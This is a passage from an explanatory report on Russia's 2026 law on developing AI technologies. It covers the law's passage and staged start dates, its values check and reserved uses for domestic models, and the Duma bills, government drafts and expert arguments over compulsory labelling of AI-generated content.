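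The case for stricter rules is that individuals can have less recourse than companies when AI makes a mistake. A company that buys a bad AI tool can stop using it or sue the supplier. Someone who loses a benefit because of an automated decision may not know that AI was involved, which makes it difficult to appeal. The government was also setting targets for ministries to adopt AI, so people would face such decisions more often, in services where they usually can't choose another provider.

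Citizens kept an important protection under the law on personal data, which generally prohibits decisions with legal consequences for a person if they rest only on automated processing of that person's data, unless the person agrees in writing. BGP Litigation considered the March draft noticeably weaker because it required only notice and a right to appeal. Dropping the chapter may have avoided a conflict with this stronger rule. But the rule is less useful when an official formally makes the decision and simply follows the AI's recommendation.

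According to BFM.ru, Kasperskaya also objected that the Duma had passed the bill within a week of its introduction, which she called unprecedented for the IT industry, and had ignored experts' opinions. Digital Policy Alert dates the introduction to 25 June, 13 days before the bill passed. That is still very quick for a text so different from the one the ministry had published for public comment.

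### Passage and entry into force

The Duma passed the bill in its second and third readings on 8 July 2026. The Federation Council, the upper house, approved it on 17 July, as Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported, and Putin signed it on 26 July. It takes effect in stages:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | The first provisions take effect, including the legal definitions of AI and large foundation models |
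| 1 March 2027 | The two statuses, the developers' duties and the government's power to reserve uses for domestic models take effect |
| 1 September 2032 | The transition period ends for systems already using other models on 1 March 2027, provided they process and store their data in Russia |

Pepeliaev Group does not list the copyright exemption among the delayed provisions, so the exemption apparently took effect in September 2026. If so, it began six months before any model could get the status it depends on. Even without that gap, a developer has to train a model before the model can pass the values check, and it is unclear whether the exemption would still cover the training if the model then failed.

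### Did the law contain no prohibitions?

On 8 October 2026 Grigorenko told Вести that Russia had fairly soft rules for AI and "no prohibitions". He said the framework law defined AI and gave the state tools to support Russian developers. There is a good argument for this approach. Safety duties cost money even when a product is harmless, and Russian developers already had less computing power and investment than their foreign competitors. AI also changes quickly, and the government can amend its own regulations faster than the Duma can amend a law. Vyacheslav Volodin, the Duma's speaker, made a similar point about saving time in remarks from Российская газета, quoted in a linux.org.ru forum post, *Госдума России приняла закон "О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта"* (2026).

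Taken literally, Grigorenko's description is mostly right. The law does not ban any type of AI, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko confirm that people and companies may still use foreign models. The government had considered banning foreign models but dropped the idea in June, according to CNews. The final text also omits the March draft's provision for restricting cross-border AI.

However, from March 2027 the government can name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. For a hospital or ministry in one of those cases, this amounts to a ban on all other models, although the law does not call it one. It would therefore have been more accurate to say that there are no prohibitions yet. The explanatory note mentions state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the list could grow. Two weeks before Grigorenko's interview, a Vesti headline said that Russia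 would determine which sectors would use only domestic AI.

The values requirement also matters in practice. After Putin signed the law, Grigorenko said that AI models must fully comply with Russian legislation and traditional values, and that it had been important to give Russian AI "its own color", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). But the law requires the check only for models seeking a status. A developer can avoid it by giving up state support, the copyright exemption and the reserved markets, which a large Russian developer is unlikely to do.

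The Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* describes the law as a way to turn AI into an instrument of state ideology and propaganda. The center is based in a country at war with Russia, and its description goes further than the law's text, which does not specify how models should answer. But the government will write the test, and could require particular answers on history, the war or family life. How far the law controls the output of Russian models will depend mainly on that procedure.

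### No second package

On 24 September 2026 Grigorenko denied that a second package of measures was coming for the AI law, according to another Вести headline. The government still had to write, among other things, the values procedure, the rules for granting the two statuses, the list of reserved uses and the support measures. It can do this through regulations, so the denial is believable if it referred to a new federal law.

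There was, however, weak evidence of a separate bill. In July the law firm Firm.One wrote in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) that work was continuing on other federal laws on the safe use of AI, but its example was the March draft, from which the new law had developed. Firm.One also describes a proposal to make AI a strategic industry, in which foreign investors would need government approval. The wording could affect companies that merely use AI components in their products, so the rules could become considerably stricter even without a second package.

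Firm.One also raises a competition problem. Training large models is expensive, so there will be few developers, and state support and reserved markets will strengthen those that qualify. The competition authority could then treat them as dominant companies and act against them if, for example, they refused others access to data without good reason. The law could therefore help create market power that the competition authority would have to control.

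### AI as the main cyberthreat

On 29 September 2026 Grigorenko told a technology summit in Moscow that AI was probably the main threat to cybersecurity and was radically changing the field, according to РИА Новости. The agency's report quotes no remedy from him, national or international. The problem calls for international cooperation, because an attacker can use a foreign model from another country, where Russian law has little effect. The March draft had a section on cooperation, but according to KKMP the section's aims included promoting Russian AI abroad and creating a "single space" of trusted technologies under Russian leadership. Countries that do not accept that leadership would have little reason to join.

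Grigorenko's warning is compatible with light rules for Russian developers if most of the danger comes from attackers using other models, because more paperwork for Russian companies would not stop those attackers. The warning is harder to reconcile with removing the duties on operators of AI systems. The March draft would have required operators to test whether their systems could serve illegal purposes, keep records of incidents and immediately shut down a system that threatened state security or people's lives. The signed law imposes security duties only on developers of sovereign and national models, and those duties do not begin until March 2027.

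## Whether AI content must be labelled

Russian law does not require anyone to label text, images, audio or video that AI made or altered. The 2026 AI law gives people the option of labelling some of this content, and large websites have until 1 March 2027 to provide a way to do so.

The government retreated from making the labelling of AI content compulsory. In February 2026 Grigorenko's office listed labelling among the subjects its planned bill would regulate, according to www1.ru's *Bill on the safe use of artificial intelligence is being prepared*. The digital ministry's March draft made labelling compulsory, but on 3 July ПРАЙМ quoted Grigorenko's office as saying that "labelling will be voluntary". The February and July statements came from his office, not from Grigorenko himself, but he was promoting the bill at the time, so they can be taken as his position.

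### The two bills of November 2025

Duma deputies took up AI labelling before the government did. In July 2025 Sergei Boyarsky, head of the information policy committee, called for mandatory labels on texts, videos and images. He argued that people have a right to know whether a human or an AI wrote what they are reading, according to www1.ru's *Created by Non-Humans* (2025).

The two bills that reached the Duma on 14 November were narrower. Bill 1069302-8 would have required labels on AI-made video, and bill 1069331-8 would have set fines for leaving them out. Dmitry Gusev, Alexei Zhuravlev and Mikhail Delyagin sponsored the labelling bill, according to the advertising trade site Sostav in *Госдума отклонила законопроект об обязательной маркировке ИИ-контента* (2026).

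The labelling bill defined "synthetic video material" as video that AI had wholly or partly created, altered or processed, producing an image that imitates real objects, people, events or actions. The law firm KKMP concludes that the bill did not cover text, still images or sound recordings. Sostav says it did cover text and images, but KKMP worked from the bill itself and is probably right.

The duty to label fell on the owners of social networks, video sites and other online systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Law on Information, Information Technologies, and the Protection of Information*. They would have needed two labels on each video:

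- a visible text, such as "AI-generated", in a prominent place for the whole of playback;
- a machine-readable tag in the file's metadata (the descriptive data stored with a file), recording the use of AI, the date of the tag and the site's owner.

The tag had to survive copying and downloading and be removable only with special tools. The proposed fines were 10,000–50,000 roubles for individuals, 100,000–200,000 for officials and 200,000–500,000 for companies. Even the highest fine is small for a large platform. But KKMP warned that unlabelled videos published before the law took effect might also count as violations, so a site with a large archive would have had to check many old videos.

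The Duma returned the bill on fines on 28 November 2025 because it lacked the government's written opinion, KKMP reports. Grigorenko's staff organised the government's work on bills, so the opinion would normally have gone through his office. That doesn't show that he blocked the opinion, since the sponsors may have submitted the bill without waiting for one. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Code of Administrative Offenses* lists the bill as under deliberation, but the entry has no events after the bill's introduction.

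The Duma rejected the labelling bill on 10 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Duma rejected Bill amending Law on Information*. This left the other bill with no duty to enforce. In the debate, Gusev said that 70% of citizens could not tell an AI-generated video from a real one, and that labels would improve safety at no extra cost. Anton Gorelkin opposed the bill, saying it would be hard to implement because its drafters had not settled when the label should be added or how anyone would be held responsible for its accuracy.

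Gorelkin had a point. Gusev told the Duma that people who posted unlabelled AI videos on social media would be responsible, but as KKMP reads the bill, it made the site owners responsible. Gusev was also wrong about the cost, because site owners would have had to build systems to detect AI video and change how they process uploads.

### From a duty to an option

The March draft placed the first duty on AI services instead of websites. A service of any size would have had to build a warning that both people and machines could read into the audio and video it generated. According to BGP Litigation, the warning had to be in the same medium as the material, so a synthetic voice recording would have needed an audible one.

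Social networks with more than 100,000 daily users in Russia would also have had to check for AI material and, if the warning was missing, add one or delete the post, according to KKMP. The draft would have made removing a warning an offence but did not set a penalty.

The draft also had a large loophole, because a service and its user could agree to leave out the warning as long as the user's consent was specific, informed and voluntary. Nothing in BGP Litigation's account suggests that the user needed a good reason, so a service could perhaps have offered this to every customer.

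The government dropped these duties before it sent the rewritten bill to the Duma in late June. Grigorenko's office told ПРАЙМ that it had removed the checks by social networks and online marketplaces after hearing from businesses. One reason it gave was the lack of well-developed and accessible tools for detecting AI content.

Unreliable detection is a good reason not to make platforms police their users. The March draft itself would have required platforms to warn users that AI material could be identified only with some probability. If a network received a million genuine videos a day and its detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would mislabel or delete 10,000 real videos every day.

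But an AI service can label its own output without a detector, because all of that output is synthetic. The stated reason therefore explains why the government freed platforms from their duty, but not why it also freed AI services. Pressure from business is the most likely explanation, though the office did not give its other reasons.

The signed law makes labelling voluntary. The Federation Council and the president cannot amend a bill once the Duma has passed it, so the rules that РИА Новости described on 8 July are the ones Putin signed. Anyone who uses a large foundation model to make audio or visual material may attach a warning, in a format agreed with the model's provider. Sites that publish in Russian or another language of Russia and have more than 500,000 daily users must make it technically possible to add the warning on users' pages. They do not have to look for AI content themselves,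 as the media specialist Ekaterina Dashevskaya told Известия after the signing.

Grigorenko's office called the labelling option "a step towards digital transparency". It expected labels to be in particular demand later in mass communications, education and advertising. It also acknowledged that some platforms already offered a labelling function, so the law changes little for their users.

### The attempts to restore a duty

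On 18 August 2026, within a month of the signing, Communist deputies challenged the voluntary rule by introducing bill number 1317978-8. It would require those who provide access to large AI models to label material created or altered with them. The bill's stated aims are to protect people from disinformation and reduce crime, according to РИА Новости.

The same day, CNews reported on a plan to make users responsible for labelling AI content. It came from a working group of the presidential council on civil legislation, which had already criticised the March draft. The state would set the format of the warning, but the group had not proposed a penalty for omitting it, as Sostav noted in *Пользователей могут обязать маркировать созданный нейросетями контент* (2026).

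| Proposal | Material covered | Who must label it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill 1069302-8 | Video | Website owners | Rejected on 10 June |
| Government draft of March 2026 | Audio and video | AI services, with checks by large social networks | Duties dropped in the June rewrite |
| 2026 AI law | Audio and visual material | Nobody; large sites must offer the option | In force, with the option due by 1 March 2027 |
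| Bill 1317978-8 | Material created or altered with large models | Providers of the models | Apparently still pending |
| Working group's amendments | Images, audio and video | Users | Apparently still a draft |

### Would compulsory labels work?

Supporters want labels mainly as a defence against fakes and fraud, but a fraudster will not label a fake. Alexander Tokarenko, a member of an association of information security managers, made this objection to the August proposals on the radio station Говорит Москва, in *Эксперт усомнился в эффективности обязательной маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026). He added that a false sense of security is much worse than a false sense of danger. If people get used to seeing labels on AI videos, they may trust an unlabelled video more than they should.

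This is a strong argument against the working group's plan, which depends on users being honest. It is much weaker against a duty on AI services, and Tokarenko conceded that labels might work if they were built into the AI. A fraudster using an ordinary commercial service would then get a labelled file whether they wanted one or not. Some fraudsters would switch to foreign services or run a freely available model on their own computers, where a Russian duty on services has little effect. The duty would still have some value because it would make fraud less convenient for the least skilled.

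Some marks are easier to remove than others. A visible caption can be cropped or covered. Metadata disappears if someone films the screen or if a site strips it from uploads. A digital watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture or sound. In this it resembles a paper watermark, which makers press into the sheet itself, as Yuri Markin of the Russian Academy of Sciences explains in *Маркировка данных. Борьба с дипфейками* (2025). Heavy editing or compression can still damage a digital watermark.

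One response is to punish people for removing labels, as the March draft would have done. Vladimir Nikishin, who directs an institute of information security at a Moscow law university, also recommends this in *Регулирование генеративного ИИ в целях противодействия распространению фейковой информации за рубежом* (2026). He would extend liability to people who distribute removal tools. Such penalties would deter companies and ordinary users more than criminals, who already risk heavier punishment for fraud.

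The third objection concerns ordinary editing. Andrei Svintsov, a deputy chairman of the Duma's information policy committee, said that even a common photo filter uses AI, so mandatory labelling would end with a label on everything. *Депутат ГД назвал бессмысленной идею маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026), also from Говорит Москва, reports that he described work on the opposite approach, labelling material made without AI. Вести reported that his colleague Marina Kim compared this to selling vegetables as pesticide-free. Their committee's head, Boyarsky, had called for labels on AI content, so its leadership was divided.

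Svintsov is right that broad definitions are a problem. KKMP could not tell whether bill 1069302-8 covered noise reduction or colour correction. But lawmakers can write a narrower rule. Nikishin would require a visible label only on content that could mislead people, and a machine-readable mark on the rest. Labelling human work instead doesn't avoid the problem, because someone would still have to decide whether a filtered photograph counts as human-made. Fraudsters would also have a reason to forge the label.

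Nikishin's plan also addresses the shortage of detection tools that Grigorenko's office complained of, because it would not require anyone to scan every upload. AI services would mark their output, users would disclose AI content when they publish it, and platforms would display the marks and respond to complaints.

Other countries have chosen compulsory labels despite these objections. China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since 1 September 2025. The European Union's rules, due to apply from 2 August 2026, require machine-readable marks on AI output and visible disclosure of deepfakes, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026). Nikishin notes that South Korea and Kazakhstan have also adopted labelling duties. These examples show that governments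 can legislate such a duty, but they are not evidence that it reduces deception.

Most of the evidence in the Russian debate was about the size of the problem. *Международный опыт распознавания и маркировки ИИ-контента*, a review for an interagency working group on deepfakes, puts the number of deepfakes at 500,000 in 2023 and 8 million in 2025. Its sources include Sumsub and Pindrop, which sell fraud protection and so have an interest in high figures. Nikishin cites a European finding that 16% of 1,605 fact-checking articles in December 2025 dealt with AI content. Neither figure measures whether people notice labels, believe them or fall for fewer fakes because of them. China is the best place to look for evidence of these effects because its rules have been in force longest, but Nikishin describes only what the rules require.

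On balance, marking content at the source is better than making users or platforms responsible. It costs the AI service little and catches careless deception, though probably not the most determined kind. In July, BFM.ru reported that experts had a similar doubt about the voluntary rule. They thought it might encourage self-regulation but would not by itself solve the problem of deepfakes and fraud.

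### A real video with an AI-generated voice

Someone could take a real video of a regional governor and replace only the sound, using an AI imitation of the governor's voice to announce a payment that residents can claim through a link.

Bill 1069302-8 would probably not have covered this video. AI has altered part of it, which meets the first half of the definition, but the second half requires a visual image that imitates something real, and here the image is real. A court might have accepted that the video as a whole imitates a speech that never took place, but that stretches the wording. If the fraudster had also used AI to match the governor's lips to the new words, the bill would clearly have applied.

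The March draft dealt with the case better because it covered audio. The service that generated the voice would have had to include an audible warning, and removing it would have been an offence. A large social network would then have had to check the video and either label or delete it. The fraudster could still have avoided the warning by agreeing with the service to omit it, or by generating the voice on a home computer.

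Under the 2026 AI law, labelling AI content is voluntary, and fraudsters have no reason to do it. Fraud that uses AI content is still a crime, but omitting the label is not an offence. The working group's amendments would make the label compulsory, but so far they include no penalty for omitting it.

If a cloned voice came from a large general-purpose model, the Communist bill would require the model's provider to label the recording. But many voice-cloning programs only clone voices, so they are not large foundation models under the 2026 AI law. If the bill uses the same definition, a fraudster could avoid the label by choosing one of these programs.
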